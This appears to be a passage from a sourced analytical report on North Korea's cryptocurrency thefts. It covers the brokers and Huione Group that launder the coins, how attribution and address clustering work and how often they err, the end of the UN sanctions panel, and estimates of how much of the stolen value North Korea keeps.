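Some brokers are also accused of helping with the thefts. The monitoring team says two employees of a Shenzhen company helped North Korean hackers obtain false identity documents and plan thefts between 2020 and 2022. It also connects the wallets of another trader, Wang Yicong, to four thefts between 2021 and 2024.

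The team reports that a Hong Kong broker had helped to cash out more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025, and that a Russian broker cashed out at least $60 million, some of it from other sources. Together these sums equal roughly a tenth of what the hackers stole from Bybit. The team does not say who bought the rest.

### Sim Hyon Sop and the Foreign Trade Bank

North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank was using front companies to buy goods abroad before stolen coins became a large source of money. The United States sanctioned the bank in 2013. Thompson Hine's *DOJ Charges 33 Individuals for $2.5B Scheme Violating North Korea Sanctions* (2020) describes an indictment that accused the bank of running secret branches in six countries, including Austria and Thailand, and using more than 250 front companies to make dollar payments.

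In April 2023 US prosecutors accused one of the bank's representatives, Sim Hyon Sop, of using stolen cryptocurrency for the same purpose. According to the summary of the charges in *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, hackers sent part of the proceeds of their thefts and frauds to one cryptocurrency address. Sim gave payment orders to a trader whom prosecutors know only by an online name and call Chen. Chen recruited two brokers, Wu Huihui in mainland China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong, who found front companies in Hong Kong to pay for goods in US dollars.

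A US correspondent bank would have refused a payment from the Foreign Trade Bank, but because Sim paid through front companies, the US bank would have seen only a Hong Kong company paying a supplier. Even with stolen coins to spend, Sim depended on the dollar system that sanctions were supposed to close to North Korea.

Wu also had ordinary customers. A separate indictment accuses Wu of making more than 1,500 unlicensed trades for US customers, worth just over $800,000 in total, or about $530 each on average. The monitoring team says Wu helped one North Korean hacker sell more than $2.6 million in bitcoin, over three times as much as the US trades combined.

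Prosecutors also charged Sim with laundering the wages of remote IT workers at cryptocurrency companies. If he handled both stolen coins and wages, it would be hard to tell which paid for a particular purchase. The charges are allegations, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia did not say what the goods were, what they cost or which thefts paid for them.

### Huione Group

Sim's brokers worked for him through personal contacts, but Huione Group, in Cambodia, sold similar services to almost anyone. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) describes the group's three main businesses: Huione Pay, a payment company with branches in five Cambodian cities; a cryptocurrency exchange; and Huione Guarantee (later Haowang Guarantee), a Chinese-language market on Telegram.

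"Guarantee" markets are escrow services. When a criminal hires a merchant to exchange coins, the market holds the payment until both have done what they promised. This lets both sides deal with strangers they couldn't sue. Merchants on Huione's market sold money laundering, technology for online scams, and equipment that scam compounds could use to imprison their workers. Chainalysis found that the market had processed at least $49 billion since 2021.

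FinCEN traced at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts to Huione. About $35 million of this came from the DMM Bitcoin theft, which was 11% of what the hackers stole from that exchange. Huione received at least $4 billion in criminal money between August 2021 and January 2025, so the known North Korean share was less than 1%. Huione didn't need North Korea's business, but North Korea benefited because scammers had made the service large enough to absorb tens of millions of dollars.

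A North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau also worked with Huione Pay officials between 2022 and 2024 and regularly met at least one of them. FinCEN believes the company's senior leaders knew of the connection, but the transfers it describes between them came to only tens of thousands of dollars. FinCEN thinks North Korea most likely used Huione to turn coins into cash, though it acknowledges it largely cannot see what happened to the coins after they arrived.

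In July 2024 a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a Huione wallet. Two months later Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, USDH, and advertised it as "unfreezable". Anyone who held USDH to avoid a freeze had to trust Huione to redeem it.

In May 2025 FinCEN proposed to cut Huione off from US correspondent accounts, as it had done to the Bank of Dandong, and it made the ban final that October. The group kept operating, partly by changing its names, as FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) describes:

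| Date | Action against Huione | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Huione Pay loses its Cambodian licence | A related company, H-Pay, gets a licence in June |
| May 2025 | FinCEN proposes its ban; Telegram reportedly bans the market | The market closes and sends customers to another, Tudou Guarantee, in which it had announced it was buying a stake |
| October 2025 | FinCEN's ban becomes final | H-Pay's signs replace Huione Pay's at its headquarters by November |
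| April 2026 | Cambodia reportedly revokes H-Pay's licence | FinCEN expects another successor |

In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and to any company that takes over Huione's assets or business under a new name.

The pressure did hurt Huione's customers. In December 2025, so many people tried to withdraw their money from H-Pay that it posted a notice on its door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". A launderer with money there could not have withdrawn it promptly, even though nobody had frozen it.

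### Who bears the risk of a freeze

According to Michael Barnhart, TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers. He told Greig that the launderers pay a lump sum or a percentage, and that the risk of the coins being frozen then "falls entirely on the Chinese criminal syndicates".

The terms of the sale determine who bears the loss when companies freeze stolen coins. Suppose the hackers steal $1 billion in coins and companies later freeze $300 million of it. If a syndicate has already paid a lump sum of $600 million, North Korea keeps all of it and the syndicate bears the loss. If the syndicate has instead agreed to hand over 60% of what it makes from selling the coins, North Korea gets 60% of $700 million, or $420 million. A percentage deal protects North Korea from freezes only if the syndicate pays in advance, on the full value of the coins.

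Even when a buyer pays North Korea a lump sum, the risk that the coins will be frozen probably lowers the price. Suppose the buyer needs 15 cents of every dollar for costs and profit. It can offer up to 75 cents on the dollar if it expects companies to freeze 10% of the coins, but only 55 cents if it expects them to freeze 30%. A freeze that costs North Korea nothing this time could therefore reduce what the country gets for its next theft.

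Selling the coins also doesn't protect the hackers from freezes that happen before the sale. The US Secret Service said it had worked with companies to freeze a significant part of the Binance money within minutes of the theft. North Korea bore that loss unless a buyer had already agreed to take the coins even if they were frozen.

It is hard to check how often TraderTraitor sells in this way, because on a blockchain a sale to a syndicate looks the same as a transfer between the thief's own wallets. The monitoring team agrees that the hackers probably gave some of the Bybit laundering to Chinese intermediaries. But it also says that a North Korean in Cambodia helped move the Bybit money towards brokers in Hong Kong and elsewhere, which would have been unnecessary if the hackers had sold all the coins at once. After the Binance theft, the FBI said that TraderTraitor itself was converting the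 coins.

The size of the Binance theft is another reason for doubt. A syndicate that bought all the unfrozen coins immediately would probably have needed well over a billion dollars in cash. Several syndicates might have bought them in batches, but North Korea would then have risked a freeze on the coins it had not yet sold. Barnhart's account is more plausible for smaller thefts, or for part of a large one.

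### What the launderers charge

No one seems to have published the rate brokers charge to convert North Korea's stolen coins. The monitoring team says only that brokers take "a cut", and Barnhart did not give a figure.

South Korean prosecutors charged a suspect with foreign exchange and money laundering offences, according to Herald Business' *Suspect converted HuiOne Pay coins for 1.6 billion won fee*. They accuse the suspect of receiving 747.6 billion won (about $541 million) in cryptocurrency, selling it on South Korean exchanges and handing the money to Chinese traders. The suspect's fee for this one stage of turning coins into cash was about 0.2% of the total. The case has no stated connection to North Korea.

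The suspect apparently converted other people's money without buying the coins, so someone else would have taken the loss if the funds were frozen. A syndicate that buys stolen coins outright takes that risk itself and would want much more than 0.2%. For a theft the size of Bybit's, a 0.2% fee would cost North Korea $3 million, while a 20% discount would cost it $300 million. Any estimate of what North Korea keeps therefore depends heavily on the brokers' rate, which is unknown.

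### Buying and selling in stablecoins

North Korea can skip the broker if the other side of a deal accepts cryptocurrency. The monitoring team lists five such deals, all in USDT:

| Date | Goods | Value | North Korea's role | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Several tons of gold | About $300 million | Seller | Looked for a buyer |
| 2024 | Russian fuel | Not given | Buyer | Tried to pay |
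| Late 2024 | Portable air-defence missiles for a buyer in Sudan | Over $10 million | Seller | Had a contract |
| January 2025 | Military communications equipment, including radios and ground radar, for a customer in Laos | Not given | Seller | Sold, partly for USDT |
| 2025 | Armoured vehicle | Nearly $1 million | Buyer | Planned to buy |

*It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) cites the team's report as evidence that the hackers may sometimes not need to cash out. The list only weakly supports this. North Korea was the seller in three of the five deals, and those sales would have brought in USDT without using any stolen coins. The team does not say that either of the two purchases went through.

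The team also says North Korean officials used USDT in the sale and transfer of copper, which is used to make munitions. It gives no date, quantity or trading partner, and does not make clear whether North Korea was buying or selling. A sale would also breach the UN ban on copper exports, but it would raise money for weapons rather than supply metal to make them.

### Can a theft be matched to a weapon?

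No public evidence shows that money from a particular theft paid for a particular weapon. The closest case is the Ronin theft. The monitoring team says a representative of Saeng Pil Trading Company in Cambodia controlled accounts holding some of the Ronin money and moved part of it through Huione Pay in 2023. Saeng Pil, also known as Green Pine, trades weapons for the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

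This shows that an arms dealer received stolen coins, but it doesn't show that the dealer bought arms with them. The bureau also commands the hackers, so it may have asked one of its people in Cambodia only to help launder the money. In the Sim case, prosecutors say that stolen coins paid for goods, but they have not said publicly that those goods were for weapons.

Much of the team's evidence is unpublished information from its member governments. The team says it checked this against several sources and has high confidence in its findings, but outsiders can't repeat the checks. North Korea rejects the team's work altogether, and in September 2026 called the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

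Matching a theft to a weapon may also matter less than it seems, because stolen money can help pay for missiles without ever reaching a missile supplier. If it pays for fuel, the state can spend what it would have spent on fuel on missiles instead. The best evidence of this would come from the state's whole budget, which North Korea does not publish. US officials have claimed that cybercrime pays for about half of the missile programme, but that is an estimate of total funding and does not trace any one theft.

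### Why host countries matter

Hackers can move coins without any government's permission, but brokers and bankers live in a particular country and need bank accounts, so the local police can stop them. Since 2023, members of the monitoring team have given China identifying details of five traders, including photographs and bank account numbers for some of them. China did not indicate that it had taken any action, so the traders may have gone on working for North Korea with little fear of arrest.

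Cambodia responded to pressure, but slowly. Its central bank had banned payment companies from dealing in cryptocurrency since 2018, so it already had grounds to act against Huione Pay. Three governments complained about the company in late 2024, and it lost its licence within months. The central bank then licensed H-Pay, which took over Huione Pay's offices.

An arrest can damage a company more than the loss of its licence. Prince Group, a Cambodian company that the United States accuses of running a huge scam operation, collapsed in 2026 after its chief executive was arrested and extradited to China. *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) reports that its managers still tried to keep their money by moving it to shell companies, relatives and assistants. In November the US Treasury sanctioned another 41 companies connected to the group.

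North Korea can also spread its people among several countries. Lee (2026), in *Laos serves as lesser-known hub for North Korea's illicit cyber operations*, reports that only an estimated 20 to 40 of its IT workers are in Laos, where North Koreans can get a visa on arrival. The former CIA analyst Soo Kim says small groups like these attract less attention and are cheaper to move if someone discovers them. The sums can also be small, as in March 2026, when the US Treasury sanctioned the head of one team in Laos over several dozen transactions totalling just over $70,000.

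Other governments can put more pressure on a host country that tolerates the brokers. South Korea signed extradition and legal assistance treaties with Laos in December 2025, though analysts told Lee they doubted Seoul had the political will to press for enforcement. Before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the monitoring team warned 35 governments about North Korean workers in their countries and offered to publicise any action those governments took.

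The United States can also act against a company directly when its host country does not. In November 2026 FinCEN prohibited US financial institutions from processing transfers to a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Seychelles. Reddy (2026) reports in *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering* that FinCEN linked the exchange to at least $16.7 billion in crime-related transactions, some of them North Korean. The order makes it harder for the exchange to deal in dollars but does not stop customers from trading one coin for another there.

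## How thefts are attributed to North Korea and who checks

To blame North Korea for a theft, investigators have to work out who took the coins and whom the thieves worked for. Blockchain records help mainly with the first part. They can show that the same people handled money from two thefts, but they don't show anyone's nationality or employer. That evidence has to come from computers, email accounts, informants or intercepted messages, and governments keep much of it secret.

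### From malware to a named programmer

The FBI's 2018 complaint against the programmer Park Jin Hyok is still one of the most detailed public cases. It describes unusual code that appeared in malware from the Bangladesh Bank theft and the Sony Pictures attack, and in an early version of WannaCry. The match suggested that the attackers shared a programmer, or at least a collection of tools, but it could not show who they were.

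The investigators got further by tracing the email and social media accounts that the hackers had used to research and approach their targets. People had logged in to some of these accounts from North Korean internet addresses. Other linked accounts belonged to Park, who had used them in an ordinary programming job for Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company in China. The investigators tied Park to the attacks largely through an alias, "Kim Hyon Woo", which more than one person may have used, so the case against North Korea is stronger than the case against Park personally. North Korea's foreign ministry denied that Park existed.

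Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared malware | Two attacks used the same tools | Criminals copy and sell code |
| Shared servers | The same people may have run both attacks | Hackers rent servers and hijack other people's |
| Accounts and identities | Names, employers and places of login | Several people can use one account, and a login can pass through another country |
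| Shared wallets | Money from two thefts reached the same people | The wallet may belong to a launderer with several clients |
| Laundering habits | The thieves acted like those in earlier cases | Others can copy the habits or hire the same launderers |
| Secret intelligence | Possibly who gave the order | Outsiders can't check it |

### Which addresses belong together

Tracing companies use address clustering to work out which addresses one person or company controls. *Heuristic*, a law firm's guide to these methods (2025), quotes a US court's example of the main rule, which analysts call the co-spend rule. In the example, a Bitcoin wallet has three addresses, holding 1.5, 2 and 3 bitcoin, and its owner wants to pay someone 4.5. No single address holds enough, so the wallet has to combine two of them, say the second and third. Spending from an address requires its private key, so an observer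 can infer that one person controls both.

The first address may join the cluster later, through change. The owner cannot spend only part of what an address holds, so the wallet spends all 5 bitcoin, sending 4.5 to the seller and returning 0.5 as change to a new address of its own (ignoring fees). If the owner later spends that 0.5 together with the untouched 1.5, the co-spend rule links those two addresses too. An analyst who recognises the 0.5 as change can then put all four addresses in one cluster.

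But the ledger shows only that 5 bitcoin went in and two amounts came out. The owner might have paid somebody 0.5 and kept 4.5. The analyst would then have added a stranger's address to the suspect's wallet, along with any address that later spent coins with it. Tracing software tries to avoid this by looking for clues, such as how a particular wallet program sets fees and handles change. It can also check a long chain of payments in which someone spends a large sum little by little. If an address at the end spends coins together with one from the beginning, the same wallet probably controlled the whole chain.

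The co-spend rule fails on coinjoins because it treats all the participants as one person. Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026), in *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool*, count more than 391,000 bitcoin that people have mixed this way since 2018 through services with a central coordinator. Chainalysis told the court that its software can detect coinjoins and leave them out.

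The rule is also of little use on Ethereum, where an ordinary payment comes from a single address. Investigators there follow the coins and check who sent a new address its first ether. On either network, they need outside information to identify who controls a cluster of addresses. Chainalysis gets it from leaked data, court documents, exchanges that share their addresses, and test payments it makes to services it wants to identify.

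### How often clustering is wrong

*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the co-spend rule on address records that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. The rule never grouped addresses from different reporting companies together, and it linked 71% of the address pairs that belonged to the same company. But one large company accounted for much of that success. When the researchers judged whole clusters, including addresses that no company had reported, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. This means, roughly, that only 36% of what was in the clusters belonged there, and that the clusters held 44% of what they should have. The rule failed almost completely for some companies.

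The precision figure may be too low, because some of the unreported addresses could have belonged to the companies. Commercial software also uses more than this one rule. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis's results with records police had seized from three criminal services: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5% of the results wrongly assigned an address to a service, but Chainalysis missed many addresses that did belong to the services, and its accuracy ranged from about 25% to 95%.

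An article on the website of the exchange MEXC objects that the test may have been too easy because the software's designers already had access to data on these three services. The criticism is fair, and Lubbertsen and colleagues themselves found it hard to generalise when they added a second tracing company.

The low rate of false positives is reassuring, because a falsely identified address could lead investigators to the wrong thief, while a missed one means they lose track of some of the stolen money. But both studies tested only whether addresses belonged to a known business. Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts wrongly blame North Korea for a theft, which would be difficult without a reliable list of the real culprits.

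### Tracing software in court

A US court examined tracing software closely in *United States v. Sterlingov*, the case against the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog. CoinDesk (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bisbee, who led investigations at Chainalysis, was unaware of any scientific evidence that the company's software was accurate. According to Fortune (2024), Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, who testified for the defence, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry.

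Judge Randolph Moss allowed the evidence anyway. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), he agreed with the defence that other researchers had not reviewed all the methods and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its errors. But he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable" and, if anything, cautious about grouping addresses. According to Conventus Law, he was persuaded by information from legal process and data leaks, agreement with other tracing tools, and the lack of any identified false positives despite wide use.

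The absence of known mistakes is weak evidence if nobody systematically looks for false positives. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, official guidance on the rule for expert evidence is that judges should obtain an estimate of a method's error rate where possible, but Moss had none. The Delft study of the three seized services, published the following year, supports the ruling better than the absence of known mistakes did.

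The defence also wanted to inspect the software's source code, but the court refused, according to an opinion piece on the Bitcoin site TFTC. Chainalysis gave the defence lawyers details of how it recognises a service's typical behaviour, under an order to keep them secret so that criminals could not learn to avoid detection. The appeals court that upheld the conviction in 2026 also accepted the tracing evidence, Law360 reported.

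None of the three men whom US prosecutors charged over the bank and cryptocurrency thefts has stood trial, so the evidence against North Korea's hackers has never been tested in this way. To charge the men, prosecutors needed to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

### Binance and Coincheck compared

Three tracing companies (TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis) publicly blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within 21 hours of its start, before any official did. White says the usual clues in such cases are how the thieves funded their wallets and made test payments before the theft, and how they laundered the coins afterwards. Elliptic also linked one of the wallets that received Binance's coins to the recent theft from Bitget.

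The link to Bitget helps identify the Binance thieves only if North Korea robbed Bitget. Even then, the wallet could belong to one of the Chinese launderers who, according to Michael Barnhart, take over TraderTraitor's coins, and those launderers could have other customers. Evidence from before the theft avoids this problem, since the launderers would probably not have been involved yet.

The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) describes the alert in which the FBI named TraderTraitor, two days after the theft, as mainly a practical warning to companies. The FBI may well have had better evidence than it published. Even without such evidence, North Korea is by far the most likely culprit, because the fake job interview, the preparations, the laundering and the shared wallet all point to it, and a mistake about one would not invalidate the others.

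Neither the private researchers who blamed North Korea for the 2018 Coincheck theft nor the supporters of the rival Russian theory seem to have published similar evidence, such as a wallet, account or server that connects the thieves to a better-documented theft. Without such evidence, it is better to call the culprit unknown than to name either country. It is tempting to guess because the theft was larger than most of those attributed to North Korea.

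### Could somebody else be to blame?

Hackers have framed North Korea before. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware they had built to resemble the Lazarus Group's. Some researchers initially blamed North Korea, but others found that the attackers had forged part of the evidence. US prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020.

A thief could imitate North Korea's malware or its fake job interviews fairly easily, because security companies publish detailed descriptions of both. Links to North Korean wallets are harder to fake, because spending from a wallet requires its private key, and a thief who sent stolen coins to one would be giving the money away. A link is therefore stronger evidence when the thieves spent from a known North Korean wallet, or sent a large sum to it, than when a few dollars arrived there.

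The size of a theft can also make people blame North Korea too quickly. White, who wrote *It's always North Korea*, called North Korea "very likely" to be behind the Binance theft before the tracing companies began to comment. This was a reasonable guess, because North Korean hackers had committed most of the largest recent thefts. But investigators may count such guesses as confirmed cases and then use them to justify the next guess.

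Suppose there have been ten large thefts. Investigators have good evidence that North Korea committed six and that someone else committed one, and they blame North Korea for the other three only because of their size. They would then say North Korea commits 90% of large thefts, when the evidence might support only 60%. The difference matters a great deal for a new theft with little or no other evidence. But if investigators find a clue that is 20 times as likely to appear when North Korea is responsible as when it isn't, the probability rises from 90% to 99.4%, or from 60% to 96.8%, so an inflated record does little harm when the new evidence is strong, as at Binance.

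Tracing companies have a commercial interest in these announcements because they sell their services to governments and exchanges, and being among the first to name a culprit is good publicity. Victims also have an interest in blaming North Korea, since losing money to a hostile state is less embarrassing than losing it to an amateur. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that Binance cited Chainalysis data when it claimed to have cut its direct exposure to criminal money by at least 96% since early 2023.

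There are some checks on this interest. Anyone can examine the public ledgers, and a company that made an obvious mistake would give its competitors a chance to challenge it, as CipherTrace's testimony against Chainalysis showed. ICIJ described a case in which tracing firms said Binance's claims had left out key crime statistics, even though exchanges are among the firms' customers. But three companies that agree have not confirmed a finding separately if they all relied on the same wallet. The FBI's conclusion might not be independent either, because US investigators buy and use the companies' software.

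North Korea denies the thefts, but it would presumably do so whether or not it was guilty, and it has not offered investigators access to the people or computers that might clear it. The more serious difficulty for outsiders is that the accusing governments also withhold much of their evidence. For years, the main international body that examined such accusations was a United Nations panel.

### Russia's veto and the end of the UN panel

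The Security Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009 to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. Its eight experts included one from Russia and one from China. The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, and examined cryptocurrency thefts alongside ship movements, coal exports and arms sales. It asked companies and governments for information but often depended on private researchers for technical findings, as it did with the Coincheck theft.

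In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the sanctions no longer suited the situation in the region and that the panel had come to serve Western governments by repeating biased information. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to need renewal every year, which would have let any permanent member end them with a veto.

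Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to continue the panel's work. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), accuses Russia of closing the panel for another reason, to avoid scrutiny of weapons it had been getting from North Korea since autumn 2023. The panel had begun to investigate the shipments. The timing supports this explanation, since Russia had voted to renew the panel in March 2023, before the shipments started. But Russia was already complaining about the sanctions before then, so it may have had both reasons.

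The panel kept working until its mandate expired at the end of April. That month three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv. According to press reports cited by the monitoring team, the experts identified the missile as North Korean.

### What changed under the monitoring team

The new team consists of the United States and ten of its allies and has no mandate from the Council. The panel could request information under a resolution that urged every UN member to cooperate. Its findings were harder to dismiss as one side's view because experts from Russia and China took part in its work. Security Council Report says that several Council members think the team lacks the legitimacy of a body the Council created. It suggests that the team could invite more countries to join and explain more about how it works.

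In return, the team can publish findings that Russia or China would have tried to block, and its members can act on them quickly. James Larsen, Australia's ambassador to the UN, said at the *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Second Report Launch Event* (2026) that Australia had sanctioned four entities and one person in response to the team's report on cyber operations. Australia imposed the sanctions on 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the report came out. The report gives far more detail on individual hackers, brokers and companies than most public accounts do.

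The sources of the information are harder to check. In its first report, the team repeatedly gives its source only as "an MSMT participating state". One such state said that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of North Korean ammunition in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. The two counts cover different kinds of ammunition, so both could be right, but a reader can't tell how the state reached its figure. The evidence on missiles is better, because the research organisation Conflict Armament Research examined wreckage in Ukraine and published its reasons for concluding that the wreckage was North Korean.

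Tracing companies come closest to providing an outside check on attributions of cryptocurrency thefts. 38 North notes that the team used private companies' attributions to connect remote IT workers to several thefts, including those from Onyx DAO and the Turkish exchange BTCTurk. Because these companies supplied evidence for the report, their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

The team's opponents have mostly challenged its legitimacy. North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called it unlawful when it was founded, and Russia objects that it bypasses the Security Council. China and Russia also blame joint military exercises by the United States and its allies for tension on the Korean peninsula, and say that Washington has done too little to encourage talks. None of these objections is evidence that the team has blamed the wrong people for any particular theft.

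The team could make its findings on thefts easier to test by publishing the addresses and the reasoning behind each one. Researchers in any country could then check the findings against the public ledgers, whether or not they trusted the eleven governments. But the hackers could also read what was published, and would learn which habits had given them away.

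## How much the thefts bring in

North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, $7.4 billion of it in the first ten months of 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). These figures are the victims' losses. North Korea can spend only what remains after companies freeze some of the coins, launderers take their cut and prices change. Under mid-range assumptions, it would keep about three-quarters of the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit but less than half of the $6.34 billion stolen from Binance.

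### The published totals

Tracing companies, governments and UN investigators have made their own counts. Chainalysis's figures come from an analysis republished by Asia Times and from statistics Greig reported after the Binance theft. SecurityWeek (2025) gives Elliptic's count, and the Associated Press gives the UN panel's. The security company CertiK published its own count in the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team listed each theft in its count.

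| Source | Period | Value stolen | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts | 2017 to 2023 | About $3 billion | 58 suspected |
| Monitoring team | 2024 | $1.19 billion | 31 |
| Chainalysis | 2024 | About $1.34 billion | — |
| Monitoring team | January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | 9 |
| Elliptic | 2025, up to October | Over $2 billion | At least 34 |
| Chainalysis | 2025, up to early December | At least $2.02 billion | — |
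| CertiK | 2025 | $2.06 billion | 79 |
| Chainalysis | All years to the end of 2025 | At least $6.75 billion | — |
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion | 100 |
| Chainalysis | 2021 to 2026 | Over $13 billion | — |

Chainalysis's two long-run totals, $6.75 billion and over $13 billion, are consistent. Adding the four large thefts of 2026 (Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and Binance) to the first gives about $14.1 billion, and the second excludes thefts before 2021.

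Chainalysis and TRM Labs disagree more about earlier years. TRM Labs' total implies that North Korea had stolen $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, about $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis found. The gap probably reflects different views about which thefts North Korea committed. The 2018 Coincheck theft could account for $530 million of such a gap. CertiK attributes that theft to North Korea, although the evidence is poor.

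North Korea's income from these thefts is so uneven that an annual average is a poor guide to it. TRM Labs' figures average $600 million a year from 2017 to 2025, but the hackers then stole more in ten months than in those nine years combined. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up 71% of the total.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates for 2025 range from 9 to 79 thefts, but their total value ranges only from $1.65 billion to $2.06 billion, because the Bybit theft makes up most of every total. Without Bybit, the monitoring team's figure is $186 million and Elliptic's is over $540 million, though the two cover almost the same months.

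Like the monitoring team, Elliptic left out doubtful cases. According to Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency this year* (2025), Elliptic knew of many other thefts that showed some signs of North Korean work but lacked enough evidence, and it assumed that some victims never report their losses. Most counts are therefore probably too low, although any thefts wrongly attributed to North Korea would inflate them.

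CertiK puts the 78 thefts other than Bybit in 2025 at about $560 million, little more than a third of the Bybit loss. These figures don't support its argument that hundreds of small thefts together rival the giant ones. CertiK also cites the investigator Taylor Monahan for a total of $6.75 billion across 263 thefts up to early 2026, but Chainalysis gives the same total for a slightly different period. CertiK then discusses a "discrepancy" between counts without giving a second figure, so it may have confused Monahan's total with Chainalysis's.

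The choice of which thefts to count also affects the apparent trend. Elliptic said North Korea's takings almost tripled in 2025, which puts its figure for 2024 at roughly $700 million. Chainalysis reported a rise of 51% because it had counted nearly twice as much in 2024. Leaving out the PlayDapp and WazirX thefts, for instance, would account for most of the difference between the two 2024 totals.

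The US Department of State later said that North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the monitoring team's report (quoted in O'Kane (2026), *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*). That figure is hard to fit with any of the counts above. Elliptic's total had already passed $2 billion in October, when the report came out, and Chainalysis's was still only $2.02 billion in early December. Much of the extra $400 million may have come from earlier thefts that the team had left out.

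North Korea's share of stolen cryptocurrency depends on which thefts and months are counted. Chainalysis blamed North Korea for 76% of the money stolen from cryptocurrency services in 2025. North Korea's $2.02 billion was 59% of the $3.4 billion total stolen that year, which includes $713 million taken from individuals' wallets. TRM Labs also reported 76% in *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), but for the first four months of 2026. By the end of October, the figure had risen to 85%.

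All these totals include coins that companies later froze. TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total, for example, includes the nearly $2.7 billion it reported frozen after the Binance theft. Sources differ on whether to list thefts in which the thief gave the money back. CertiK lists the $62 million Munchables theft among North Korea's notable incidents, but the monitoring team's table for 2024 omits it.

Most counts value coins at the time of the theft, but their figures still vary slightly. The monitoring team's report gives the Bybit loss as $1.4 billion, $1.46 billion and nearly $1.5 billion in different places. Published figures for the Binance loss run from $6.3 billion to $6.4 billion, including the $6.36 billion in TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). Rounding and overnight price changes can explain these differences. Binance's own figure of $6.34 billion is the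 most useful because the company had to replace every coin.

Estimates of the frozen sum vary more. White put it at roughly $3 billion the day after the theft, and the Reuters report on AsiaOne put it at $2.85 billion four weeks later.

### From the value stolen to the money kept

The money North Korea keeps from a theft can be written as a product:

Net proceeds = *V* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*) × *p*

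Here *V* is the value stolen, *f* is the share that companies freeze before North Korea sells it, *d* is the launderers' discount, and *p* is the coins' price at sale divided by their price at the theft. If hackers steal $100 million, companies freeze 10%, launderers take 20% of the rest and the price falls by a quarter, North Korea keeps $100 million × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or $54 million.

For Bybit, *f* was under 4% two months after the theft. For Binance it is already 45%, and it could rise because most of the coins have not yet reached a buyer. Nobody has published *d*, so the table's values for it are assumptions, as are the price changes. The values for *d* range from a modest fee for moving coins to the discount a syndicate might demand for taking on the risk of a freeze.

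| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers' discount | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Price change before sale | Down 20% | None | Up 10% |
| Share of Bybit coins frozen | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Net proceeds from Bybit** | **$0.7 billion** | **$1.15 billion** | **$1.5 billion** |
| Share of Binance coins frozen | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| **Net proceeds from Binance** | **$1.2 billion** | **$2.8 billion** | **$3.6 billion** |

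The Binance thieves took more than four times as much as the Bybit thieves, but in the middle case North Korea keeps only about two and a half times as much as it kept from Bybit. The Binance row is a forecast, since the launderers had probably sold little of the stolen cryptocurrency by late November. The Bybit row is hard to check because the monitoring team does not say how much cash North Korea got for the coins.

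With $3.49 billion of Binance's coins unfrozen, each extra ten percentage points of discount costs North Korea about $350 million, more than the whole Drift theft.

Price changes can matter as much if the thieves wait to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that ether lost 27% of its value in the first eight weeks of 2025, when the Bybit theft took place. According to Chainalysis, North Korea's launderers usually take about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a large theft, so they can often limit this risk. The Drift thieves seem to have accepted the risk. They swapped the stolen tokens for USDC and then for ether, and as of late April they had not moved the ether since the day of the theft. TRM Labs expected them to take months or years to sell it. USDC would have kept its value, but its issuer could have frozen it.

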